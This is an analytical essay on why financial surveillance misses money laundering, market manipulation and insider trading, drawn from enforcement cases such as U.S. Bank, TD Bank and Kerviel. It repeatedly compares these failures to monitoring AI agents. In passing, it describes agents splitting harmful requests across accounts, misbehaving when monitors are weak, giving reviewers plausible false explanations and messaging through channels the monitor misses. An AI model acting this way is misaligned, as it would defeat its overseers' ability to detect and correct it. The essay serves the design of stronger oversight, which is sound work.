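Banks can also close a risky channel or avoid the customers who use it. The banks that GAO studied limited some higher-risk activities to manage their compliance costs. Commonwealth Bank ended its relationship with more than 4,800 customers between July 2012 and December 2017, but the agreed facts do not show how many had done anything wrong. An honest shopkeeper who loses her account this way may never find out why, or have a chance to explain her deposits, because the bank can't tell her about a suspicious matter report.

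Commonwealth Bank gave customers 30 days' notice before closing an account. That gives an honest business time to arrange another way to pay its staff, but in 20 cases money laundering continued during the notice period. Closer monitoring during those 30 days would help limit the laundering, and would harm innocent customers less than closing accounts without warning.

### Recruiting new identities

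A rule applied to each customer can't detect splitting if each deposit seems to come from a different customer. Launderers have traditionally had to recruit couriers, who want payment and may talk to the police. Thomas says that AI tools can now produce a false passport, payslips, bank statements and an employment history within minutes. AUSTRAC issued a similar warning in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Watchdog Says Money Launderers Ramping Up AI for Scams* (2026).

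The less an identity costs, the more finely a launderer can split the money. Suppose a courier costs $500. Five of them cost $2,500, or about 5% of the $48,000, and each deposits $9,600. If a convincing false identity costs $20, the launderer can buy 50 for $1,000 and move only $960 through each. A random check of 5% of transactions would probably still catch something, but it would expose only two or three of the 50 identities, which the launderer could replace for about $50.

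A network rule works better when the money eventually comes back together. Fifty accounts paying the same company stand out however small the payments are. They stand out less if the payments go through several banks, or if the launderer spends the money separately from each account. Thomas describes "micro money laundering", in which criminals make small, frequent transactions across many businesses, so each business sees almost nothing unusual. AUSTRAC found the pattern by analysing the transactions in bulk through the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which banks and government agencies combine their data.

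Innocent people are at risk when their connections look suspicious in the data. Flatmates share an address, relatives share a phone, and recent immigrants may send money through the same community shop. Combining data from several banks reveals more of these coincidences, and one bank's mistaken suspicion of a customer could spread to the others. Stricter identity checks create a different problem, because they exclude people who lack the right documents.

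### When splitting is cheap

Splitting transactions is easiest when people know the threshold, can get new identities with little effort, and face monitors that cannot combine their records. Fixing only one of these weaknesses leaves the others. A secret threshold does not help much if identities are so easy to get that people can keep each one far below any likely limit, and combining records reveals little if the monitors cannot tell which accounts belong together.

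All three conditions could easily hold for harmful tasks that people split across AI sessions or accounts. A user can learn what a model refuses by asking it, opening another account may take only an email address, and competing developers do not normally see one another's logs. Developers could make new accounts harder to get or share information about suspicious users, but both measures would affect many innocent customers, as they do in banking.

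Even with full access to the records, splitting would be harder to detect with AI agents than with bank deposits. Five deposits of $9,600 add up to $48,000, but a monitor reviewing five harmless-looking requests for pieces of computer code would have to work out what the pieces could do together.

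## Estimates of how much market abuse surveillance misses

Economists' estimates suggest that regulators prosecute about one in 300 manipulations of closing prices and between 14% and 28% of insider trading ahead of mergers. Nobody has a sound count of the money laundering that banks miss. Share trading is easier to study because exchanges record every price and trade, and a merger announcement later reveals what an insider would have known.

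Both estimates use detection-controlled estimation, a method that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990 and applied to nuclear safety violations and tax evasion.

### Counting cases that nobody caught

The method links two equations. One gives *V*, the chance that an event involves abuse. The other gives *D*, the chance that the authorities catch and prosecute the abuse if it happened:

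*V* = Λ(*β*₁*x*₁) and *D* = Λ(*β*₂*x*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are lists of characteristics, such as how heavily a share trades, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the weights on them. The S-shaped curve Λ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. An event leads to a prosecution with probability *V* × *D*. All other events look alike, whether they were innocent or involved abuse that was not prosecuted. A computer searches for the weights that best explain which events led to prosecutions.

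To separate the equations, researchers need a characteristic that affects abuse but not detection, or the reverse. Timing helps them find one. A jump in trading just before a merger announcement may attract a regulator's attention, but an insider has to decide whether to trade before seeing the full jump.

Suppose regulators prosecute insider trading in 100 out of 2,000 mergers, with 500 mergers in each of these four groups:

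| Prosecutions | Few people knew of the deal | Many people knew |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary trading beforehand | 5 | 15 |
| Unusual trading beforehand | 20 | 60 |

These estimates assume that the number of people who know the inside information affects only whether insider trading happens, and that unusual trading affects only whether regulators catch it. Under those assumptions, insider trading is three times as common when many people know, and regulators are four times as likely to catch it after unusual trading.

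The total number of cases is harder to estimate, because different totals can produce the same table. If insider trading occurs in 10% of the deals in one group and 30% in the other, and regulators catch 10% and 40% of it respectively, there were 400 cases. If it occurs in 20% and 60%, and they catch 5% and 20%, there were 800. Either way, regulators catch insider trading in 1% of the deals in the first group and 12% in the second.

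Researchers have to infer the detection rate from the shape of the curve. If regulators already catch nearly everyone whose trading is very conspicuous, prosecutions cannot rise much as trading becomes even more conspicuous. A levelling-off in the data therefore indicates how close detection is to 100%, but only if the researchers chose the right curve. This makes the method more reliable for comparisons than for estimating totals.

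### Closing prices

A fund's reported value usually depends on closing prices, so a manager can raise it by buying heavily in the last minutes of the month. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) collected 184 usable instances from US and Canadian prosecutions for manipulating closing prices. Each instance involved one stock on one day, and they compared these with about 1.25 million stock-days without a prosecution.

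They estimate that somebody manipulated 1.08% to 1.14% of closing prices, or two to three a year for the average stock. For each instance that regulators prosecuted, there were another 308 to 326 that they did not. This means they prosecuted about 0.3%. (The paper gives 0.4%, apparently because it rounded the prosecution rate first.)

Surveillance may have detected some of the rest. Regulators told the researchers that they detect a good deal of manipulation but don't prosecute it because they would have to prove intent. Proving intent often takes a recorded phone call or an email, and an AI trader that learned to manipulate by trial and error might not leave that kind of evidence.

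Manipulators also seem to act when surveillance is less likely to lead to prosecution. On the 1% of stock-days when manipulation was most likely, the estimated chance that automated surveillance would lead to a prosecution was only 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on other days. A developer that tests its monitor by staging misconduct at random times could therefore overestimate how much the monitor catches, if its agents misbehave mostly when the monitor is weak.

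The evidence for the total is thin. All 184 instances come from eight legal cases. Prices on the days that the model rates most suspicious look much like prices on other days, which Comerton-Forde and Putniņš interpret as a sign that manipulators hide their manipulation. But prices would also look similar if the model were selecting days without manipulation.

They also removed each legal case in turn and checked whether the model could identify it from the others. It ranked a prosecuted stock-day above an unprosecuted one about 90% of the time. This strong result shows that the model can detect the kind of manipulation that regulators prosecute, which may differ from the kind they miss. The figure of one in 300 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

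The study also links a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per stock to 2.0% less manipulation and a 1.5% higher prosecution rate. But budgets rose fairly steadily over the period, so these estimates may include the effects of other gradual changes.

### Insider trading before announcements

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, applied the method to 453 US cases from 1996 to 2016.

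| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Announcements with a prosecution | 365 of 6,712 (5.4%) | 88 |
| Estimated share with insider trading | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| Margin of error for that share | 16.2% to 22.8% | 3.1% to 8.9% |
| Modelled chance of prosecution | 13.8% | 14.3% |

The merger figures imply two different rates at which regulators prosecute insider trading. If 19.8% of mergers involved insider trading and 5.4% led to a prosecution, regulators prosecuted about 28% of the affected deals, twice the modelled rate of 14%. One reason for the gap is that the model predicts prosecutions in only 3% to 4% of mergers. That is at least a quarter below the actual rate, though Patel and Putniņš describe it as close.

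The earnings figures are much less consistent with each other. If insiders traded before 5.1% of announcements and regulators prosecuted 14.3% of those cases, 0.7% of announcements would have led to a prosecution. At that rate, 88 prosecutions would imply about 12,000 announcements. But 3,000 companies reporting every quarter make that many in one year, and the study covers 21. Either insiders trade before far fewer than 5% of announcements, or regulators prosecute far fewer than 14% of the cases.

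An independent study supports the merger estimate. Fortune (2014) reported that professors at New York University and McGill University looked for suspicious options trading before 1,859 deals and concluded that about a quarter may have involved insider trading. Their method does not depend on prosecutions, but it can count rumour-driven trading as insider trading, and it misses insiders who buy only shares.

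Patel and Putniņš also checked share prices and trading volumes just before the announcements. Deals their model rated as likely to involve insider trading differed from the others in the way we would expect if insiders had traded. This is a useful test because the equation for insider trading does not include those price and volume changes. A comparison with the annual number of informal inquiries by US authorities is less useful, because the correlation was only about 0.3 over 21 years, which could easily be chance.

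After the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began paying whistleblowers in 2010, the estimated chance of prosecution for trading ahead of earnings roughly tripled, and the estimated amount of such trading fell. Other enforcement intensified around the same time, so the programme may not explain all of the change. It plausibly had some effect, though, because a colleague may know about an inside tip that no trading pattern would reveal.

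### Insiders who trade more carefully

Insiders adjust to the risk of prosecution, which can make the remaining cases harder to find. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) examined more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations and used two changes in legal risk to measure how insiders respond.

In 2014, an appeals court narrowed insider trading law in a way that mainly helped people who traded on second-hand tips. Their trading then rose by 31% of a standard deviation. By contrast, insiders made up a smaller share of trading in the New York district led by Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor known for pursuing insider traders, during his tenure. The tips they used were also more valuable, by 20% of a standard deviation, which suggests that they passed up smaller opportunities.

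Trading less, or more slowly, makes an insider less conspicuous. Someone who buys 10,000 shares in one day accounts for 20% of trading in a stock with a daily volume of 50,000. If they spread the purchase evenly over ten days, they account for 2% of each day's trading.

The study includes only insiders whom the SEC caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates too low, because regulators who look for unusual trading will mostly catch people who take few precautions. *Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019), an earlier version of the research, supports this with its finding that insiders exposed by whistleblowers had reduced their trades more sharply than other insiders when a 2010 law increased the legal risk.

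A fall in alerts after a crackdown can therefore mean less abuse, better concealment or both. A developer that retrained its agents every time a monitor flagged them would face the same uncertainty.

### Whether better surveillance reduces abuse

*Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013) compared 22 stock exchanges from 2003 to 2011. A one-standard-deviation improvement in surveillance was associated with 67% fewer suspected cases of insider trading, but 26% more profit per case. Together, these figures imply that total profits from suspected insider trading were about 58% lower.

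More detailed trading rules did not do as well. An equally large improvement in the rules was associated with 23% fewer cases but 53% more profit per case. Total profits would therefore have risen by about 17%, even though the drop in cases alone would make the rules look successful.

Organisations with a commercial interest in surveillance identified the cases from trading data, and the cases are only suspected. If insiders learned to avoid suspicious patterns, the number of cases would fall even if the amount of insider trading did not. Bigger profits in the remaining cases are consistent with Bharara's effect on insiders, who seem to have taken risks mainly on the best tips.

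The same three researchers studied sudden price movements at the end of the day in *High Frequency Trading and End-of-Day Price Dislocation* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013). The arrival of high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells thousands of times a day, was associated with about 21% fewer suspected cases of manipulation. Surveillance and enforcement seemed to matter less. But a case counted as suspected only if, among other things, the price jumped and then reversed the next morning. Fast traders may remove that pattern by trading against the jump, even when someone has tried to manipulate the price.

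These studies differ in how much they rely on prices. The options study and the exchange comparisons use market data to decide what counts as suspicious, so they have no separate proof of abuse. Patel and Putniņš use prices to check an estimate derived from prosecutions, which is more convincing. Prices give little support to the estimate for closing-price manipulation. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta get the trades from investigators' records and use prices mainly to value the tips.

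Most work by AI agents has no equivalent of a share price. For example, an agent that copies confidential files does not move a market. An authority would therefore need other records that the monitor does not control, such as customer complaints, refunds or the bank statements of a company whose agents make payments.

### Spoofing and the audit trail

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $10.04, but buyers are bidding only $10.00. The trader enters orders to buy 50,000 shares at slightly lower prices. Other people see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. Once somebody pays $10.04 for the 1,000 shares, the trader cancels the buy orders. The trader makes $40 more than by selling at $10.00, and software can repeat the process all day.

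The record of completed trades shows only an ordinary sale of 1,000 shares. To find the spoofing, a monitor needs every order and cancellation, in the right sequence. Honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices change, so one cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing. A monitor has to look for a trader who repeatedly places large orders on one side of the market and cancels them after making small trades on the other.

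A trader can make detection harder by placing the misleading orders on one exchange and selling on another, so that the first exchange sees only cancelled orders and the second sees only a normal sale. If the trader also uses two brokers, investigators have to establish that both accounts belong to the same person.

The United States built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to join such records. In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened. The SEC responded in 2012 by requiring exchanges to create a single database that tracks each order from its receipt by a broker to its execution or cancellation. The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, so if a scheme used misleading futures orders to move share prices, the CAT would still show only the share orders.

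The audit trail's annual budget had reached roughly $250 million by 2025, and brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal court invalidated the funding plan but put its decision on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The amount of personal data in the system was also disputed, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) reduced the customer information the system holds.

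In November 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the 2012 rule and take control of the database from 29 exchanges and associations. Congress would fund the database, and exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the public can comment until January 25, 2027.

An audit trail for AI agents would raise the same questions of cost and privacy. It would also need an identifier for each customer that stays the same across developers.

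### Gaps that nobody noticed

Surveillance can also miss abuse because the data never reach it. In March 2024, two US banking regulators fined JPMorgan Chase a total of about $348 million for weaknesses in its trade surveillance. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues.

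In May 2024, the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fined JPMorgan $200 million, half of which the bank could offset with its earlier payments. Most of the missing orders came from one exchange and a few algorithmic trading firms. JPMorgan had assumed that data straight from an exchange were complete, so it did not check them against its own records.

Like Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code, the fault produced no alarm. A venue that sends no data generates no alerts, just like a venue where everyone behaves well.

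The UK's Financial Conduct Authority described similar problems in its May 2024 newsletter, *Market Watch* 79. Some firms' alerts did not work as intended because data was missing or the firms had set them up incorrectly, and these faults could go unnoticed for a long time. A fault that affects only some shares is especially easy to miss because the alert still produces cases for analysts to review.

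Two inexpensive checks would find many of these faults. A firm can compare the number of orders it sent with the number its surveillance software received, and it can feed the software an artificial case that should trigger an alert. A company with a fleet of AI agents could run the first check by comparing the sessions on its bill from the developer with the logs its monitor received. Neither check would catch staff who deliberately move their conversations to private phones, because those messages never enter the company's records.

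### Stopping an order before it trades

Surveillance normally finds problems after a trade, too late to prevent the damage from a faulty algorithm. In 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even when an order comes from a customer's software.

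Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen when the limits are incomplete. On August 1, 2012, it installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The new software reused a setting that activated an obsolete program on the eighth, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

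The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would not have stopped them, but a limit on their total would have. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule.

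EU rules that took effect in 2018 address several of these failures. A trading firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, check how it performs under stress, and introduce it cautiously. While it runs, the firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue.

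These controls are much better at preventing accidents than abuse. An insider who buys 1,000 shares passes every limit on price, size and credit. The controls also do not require proof of intent, so a company could apply them to AI agents without knowing why an agent was misbehaving. Knight's losses suggest that companies should set limits for the whole fleet as well as for each agent, since a thousand copies could each spend a modest amount on the same mistake.

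A kill switch can cancel an order that is still waiting, but it cannot undo a trade, and Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. An AI agent also cannot take back a customer list it has emailed to a stranger, so a company would have to check such actions before the agent takes them.

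## Enforcement cases in which insiders defeated the monitoring

The surveillance gaps at JPMorgan and Commonwealth Bank began as mistakes. In other cases, insiders deliberately weakened their firm's monitoring or knew it well enough to get around it. Court filings and official inquiries describe some of these cases in detail, using internal emails and minutes that outsiders rarely see. The cases are good evidence of how monitoring fails, but not of how often it fails. Many ended in settlements, so the stated facts are those the firm and the authorities could agree on.

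### U.S. Bank's quota of alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. Every month, the software scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank reviewed a fixed number of alerts each month, though it could have reviewed every transaction above a certain score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. These facts come from the settlement that U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, published with its *Form 8-K* (2018).

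A quota on alerts hides growth that a threshold would reveal. Suppose 1,000 transactions a month score above 90, and the bank reviews 500 of them. If its business doubles, 2,000 will score above 90, but the bank will still review 500. The share it reviews falls from a half to a quarter, while the monthly number of alerts stays the same.

Reviewing the highest scores first is a sensible way to use a small staff, and U.S. Bank had a respectable reason for cutting the quota, since a separate set of 22 rules found more suspicious activity. But the bank also capped alerts from the six rules in that set that produced the most, and it reviewed only a selection of the alerts about wire transfers. In June 2013, its wire report flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. In 2012, the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion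 in assets.

U.S. Bank knew it was missing a lot of suspicious activity because it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed samples of transactions that had fallen just short of raising an alert. In 2009, 17 of 47 sampled transactions (36%) led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), although the memo describing the test gave the figure as 26%. By November 2011, the average SAR rate for the four rules the bank tested ranged from 30% to 80%. At the 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the number of SARs was only 4% of the number of alerts, so U.S. Bank was ignoring transactions much more suspicious than those a typical large bank reviewed.

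In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but the small analysis behind this claim had found that fewer than half did. The bank stopped mainly because it lacked the staff to act on the results. The employee who wrote the minutes left that out, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them.

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived that summer and ordered an end to the monthly quota. Staff replaced it with a score threshold they had set to produce about 500 alerts a month. When the officer and a colleague prepared a presentation for the chief executive, a more senior compliance executive removed the references to alert caps.

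After the caps ended, the bank reviewed six months of past transactions and found another 24,179 alerts, which led to 2,121 SARs covering $719 million in transactions. That is about nine SARs per 100 alerts, a much lower rate than in the tests, which were limited to transactions just below the thresholds. The bank and its parent paid $613 million in penalties, partly for failing to report one customer who ran an illegal lending business.

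### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

After the settlement became public in February 2018, compliance executives at TD Bank, the tenth largest US bank, compared their own testing with their rival's. One told a committee that TD Bank looked for missed reports below every threshold, whereas the rival had ignored or discontinued such tests. But TD Bank had almost stopped testing too. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

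Most payments never reached the monitoring software, which was a bigger problem than badly set thresholds. TD Bank did not monitor domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these gaps left out 92% of transactions and 74% of total transaction value, or about $18.3 trillion. Many of these payments carried little risk, so the total does not indicate how much crime the bank missed. But employees proposed monitoring some of them in 2012, 2019 and 2020, and failed to persuade their managers each time.

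The bank expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". From 2014 to late 2022, it added no monitoring rules and removed at least nine. A rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses went offline for adjustment in 2011 and did not return until late 2022.

Even where the bank did monitor payments, the monitoring could be ineffective. In 2020, it applied two existing rules to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever raise an alert. Executives then told the regulator that the bank monitored Zelle. This was true, but an inspector would have had to compare the rules with the payment limits to discover that the monitoring was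 nearly useless.

Three laundering networks moved at least $671 million through TD Bank. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, moved about $474 million, much of it by carrying cash into branches and depositing it in accounts in other people's names. He gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, about 12 cents for every $1,000 he laundered. A currency report must name the person who brings in the money, but the bank's form automatically filled in the account holder's name, and employees usually left it that way. As a result, 564 reports covering about $413 million did not name Sze.

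Employees could see that Sze was laundering money. One asked how his transactions were not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some branches sent internal reports, but the team that read them was understaffed. In August 2020, a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop reporting the same customers unless the customers' behaviour changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank was willing to accept the activity.

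In a separate scheme, five employees opened accounts for launderers in return for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. The launderers moved about $39 million to Colombia through 194,940 cash machine withdrawals. One employee opened more than a hundred accounts for people who were not present. The bank's analysts noticed the Colombian withdrawals in 2019 and recommended looking for employees who were helping the launderers, but the bank identified none of the five until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

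TD Bank agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion and to employ an independent monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Sze, a money launderer, had tried many banks and said TD Bank's controls were by far the most permissive. Launderers who can choose among banks can avoid those with good monitoring, so an industry's average standard matters less than the standard at its weakest large firm. The same would apply to people looking for a developer whose AI agents will help them commit crimes.

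### Jérôme Kerviel's explanations

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, had previously worked in its middle office, which records and checks traders' deals. His job was to make trades whose risks largely cancelled out. Instead, he bet on the direction of share prices, and his bets reached €49 billion in January 2008. Closing them cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion he had secretly made in 2007, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inquiry.

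The bank limited the net position of Kerviel's desk, which is purchases minus sales, to €125 million. If he bought €1 billion of futures, he could enter a fictitious sale of the same size, and his net position would appear as zero. He often gave the fictitious trade a distant start date, because the bank would not confirm it with the other party until a few days before that date. By then, he had cancelled it and entered a new one. The inquiry found 947 fictitious trades of this type.

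He hid his profits with fictitious losses. On March 1, 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, for an apparent loss of €22.7 million.

The bank's controls noticed him repeatedly. The inquiry counted 74 alerts about his trades, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 an indirect link and 10 no established link. (The magazine article *Opening up* gives 93, from an interim version of the inquiry.) These four checks produced 34 of the 74:

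| Check | Alerts | Example | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Missing details in trade records | 10 | Trades with no named counterparty | Staff did not verify his answers or tell their superiors |
| Trading records against the accounts | 13 | A gap of €95 million | Staff accepted even improbable explanations, and managers they told did not react |
| Newly entered trades | 6 | A trade that matured on a Saturday | Staff did not verify his answers or tell their superiors |
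| Records of two companies in the group | 5 | A gap in earnings of €1.1 billion | Staff accepted that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |

Almost everyone followed the procedures, which required staff to resolve discrepancies, and a discrepancy disappeared when Kerviel cancelled or corrected the trade. He varied his fictitious trades so that different people would ask about them, and he forged seven emails to support his answers. An assistant from the supposedly independent operations division entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inquiry left the courts to decide whether the assistant was an accomplice.

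No control covered cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates, or the total size of a trader's positions before subtracting sales from purchases. The inquiry thought that such checks would probably have exposed the trader. A calculation of how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners failed to pay finally exposed him.

The inquiry also concluded that his superiors did not know about the fraud, a finding that suited the bank, but Kerviel has always insisted that they did. The French news site Mediapart describes a report that casts doubt on their denials because there were so many alerts in 2007. Even by the bank's account, his managers had reasons to ask questions. Kerviel attributed €25 million of his declared 2007 earnings to a strategy that the inquiry estimated could have earned only about €3 million. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which also investigated, found that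 control staff resources had not matched the level of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

An AI company would repeat the bank's mistake if its reviewers asked an agent to explain a flagged action and closed the alert because the answer sounded plausible. The reviewers would need to check the answer against a record the agent could not alter, such as a supplier's own copy of an invoice.

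### Messages on private phones

Kerviel left his fictitious trades in the bank's systems, where investigators could count them. US brokers must keep their business messages, which surveillance teams search for signs of misconduct, but employees who move their conversations to private phones leave their employer nothing to search.

In December 2021, the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The derivatives regulator fined the bank another $75 million. The SEC found that the practice was widespread and that managing directors and other supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the rules, had broken them too. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of $1.1 billion for similar failures. By late 2024, the SEC had penalized more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion.

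The SEC did not have to prove that any message concealed a crime. That made the rule enforceable, since a regulator cannot easily show what was in records that a firm never kept. It also makes the penalties weak evidence of how much misconduct the messages hid. Many employees probably used WhatsApp because their clients used it.

The SEC later rewarded firms that reported their own violations. In 2024, the investment bank Qatalyst Partners did so and paid no penalty. Such leniency is useful when a regulator has no other way to learn about a missing record, but it depends on other firms still fearing a large fine.

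A company running many AI agents would face a similar problem if the agents could exchange messages through shared files or outside websites that its monitor did not cover. The company could at least block those routes, which an employer cannot do with an employee's own phone.

### What examiners count

Bankers often blame regulators for poor monitoring. Baer (2018), who led an association owned by 25 large banks, told the US Senate in *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* that inspectors grade banks on what they can see and count, such as written procedures, alerts, suspicious activity reports (SARs) and compliance staff. He compared the system to a police force that judges officers by the number of tickets they write and punishes them mainly for tickets they failed to write.

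Baer's argument depends on inspectors' incentives. When a bank helps to catch a serious criminal, the investigators usually keep the inspector out of the case, so the inspector gets no credit. If a customer turns out to be corrupt, the inspector may get the blame. It is therefore safer for the inspector to demand more alerts and more paperwork. If a $1,000 threshold raises few alerts, Baer said, inspectors may tell the bank to lower it to $250 or even to zero. Banks respond by filing reports defensively and carefully documenting every decision not to file. He knew of no bank that had been penalized for filing pointless reports.

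He proposed that FinCEN inspect the largest banks itself, with a team of 25 to 30 people. The team would talk to the investigators who use the reports. Four banks filed about half of all SARs from banks and credit unions, so a small team could cover much of the system.

Regulators have accepted part of this criticism. In December 2018, FinCEN and the banking regulators announced that they would not criticize a bank merely because a trial of a new monitoring method failed, and would not necessarily take action if the trial revealed a gap in the bank's existing monitoring. FinCEN's 2026 proposal goes further by giving banks no credit for the number of reports they file.

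The prosecutors' case against U.S. Bank, announced five weeks after Baer's testimony, is the best answer to the rest of his argument. Baer complained that many penalties involved no money laundering, only a finding that a bank had raised too few alerts. U.S. Bank's own tests showed that it was missing thousands of reportable transactions because it raised too few alerts. An inspector who looked only at the bank's successes, and not at its alert process, would have missed this.

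But Baer is right that counts are a poor measure. U.S. Bank could produce 500 alerts a month whether crime rose or fell. A below-threshold test is more informative because it estimates what the bank is missing, and its result is harder to improve without monitoring better. Inspectors should treat a decision to stop such tests as a warning sign. They should also choose the samples themselves, because a bank could pick easy ones.

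### Employees who spoke up

At both U.S. banks, employees understood the problem years before the authorities acted. U.S. Bank's first anti-money-laundering officer warned his superior in December 2009 that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He got no reply. He sent a similar memo in April 2010 and received two more investigators several months later. His successor raised concerns about unmonitored Western Union transfers in an email, and the same superior told him off for putting them in writing.

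Those warnings failed because they went to the person responsible for the problem. In 2014, two newcomers helped expose it. A new government examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of the caps and began asking questions, which some staff evaded for months. Then the second anti-money-laundering officer told a newly appointed chief risk officer, who had heard otherwise, that the regulator had never known about the caps. The chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers, who reported the results to the regulator that November.

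Howard Wilkinson, who ran the trading unit at the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, had a similar experience. In December 2013, he told executives that a customer with large payments had filed accounts in Britain that showed it as dormant. The accounts were in a public register, but the branch's monitoring had not prompted anyone to search it. Danske did not investigate fully, and the scale of the scandal became public only after journalists reported on it. The bank's 2018 inquiry found that about €200 billion had passed through the accounts of the branch's foreign customers between 2007 and 2015.

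Unlike software that scores transactions, employees can recognise a false explanation or a pointless rule, but they often have to persuade someone who would rather not know. Under US law, people who report money laundering violations can now receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. The reward gives employees a reason to go outside the firm when managers ignore a warning. It does less for a bank teller who has a suspicion but no documents, and it may attract some weak claims.

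An AI company would need a similar route for engineers who learn that it has switched off part of its monitoring. If AI agents take over reviewing alerts, the company will also employ fewer people who could notice the gap.

### Who pays for looking

Both U.S. banks owned their monitoring systems and paid for each alert review, but most of the benefit of catching criminals went to other people. Finding more suspicious activity also created more work and could lose the bank a profitable customer.

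A rough calculation shows the financial incentive to investigate fewer alerts. U.S. Bank had about 30 investigators while the caps were in place, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. If each of the roughly 200 extra people would have cost $150,000 a year, the bank saved about $30 million a year, or $150 million over five years. With a $613 million penalty, that saving is financially worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below about one in four. The salary is an assumption, and the bank was smaller in those years. The penalty also covered more than the caps, so the break-even chance may be higher.

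The incentive is stronger for an individual manager. Savings help this year's budget, while any penalty comes years later and falls mostly on shareholders. Regulators rarely fine managers personally, but FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had warned him that the caps made the system inadequate.

Société Générale fits this pattern less neatly, because the bank would have saved billions by catching Kerviel early. But its employees had less incentive to find the problem than the bank did. The people who ran the checks had little to gain from challenging a trader who seemed to be doing well, and his declared profits improved his managers' results.

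At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to U.S. Bank's managers is an executive who controls both the product's release date and the monitoring budget, which covers reviewers and computing power. A serious finding could delay a release or oblige the company to report a fault in its own model. At a company that deploys agents, the equivalent is the manager who relies on the agents' work and would have to pause them. Either could reduce the number of alerts without changing the agents, by capping how many flagged sessions people review or by leaving a new tool out of the monitoring.

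An authority could make this harder by requiring each company to disclose what share of its agents' actions the monitor covers and to continue testing samples of the sessions that raised no alert. Someone outside the product team should control the budget for those tests and have the right to send the results directly to the authority. Outside examiners placed in the company could do this work if the company cannot choose what they see. TD Bank had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and an internal audit team that reported many of the faults, but none of these safeguards could make the bank pay to fix the faults.

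## Trials of machine learning in place of fixed rules

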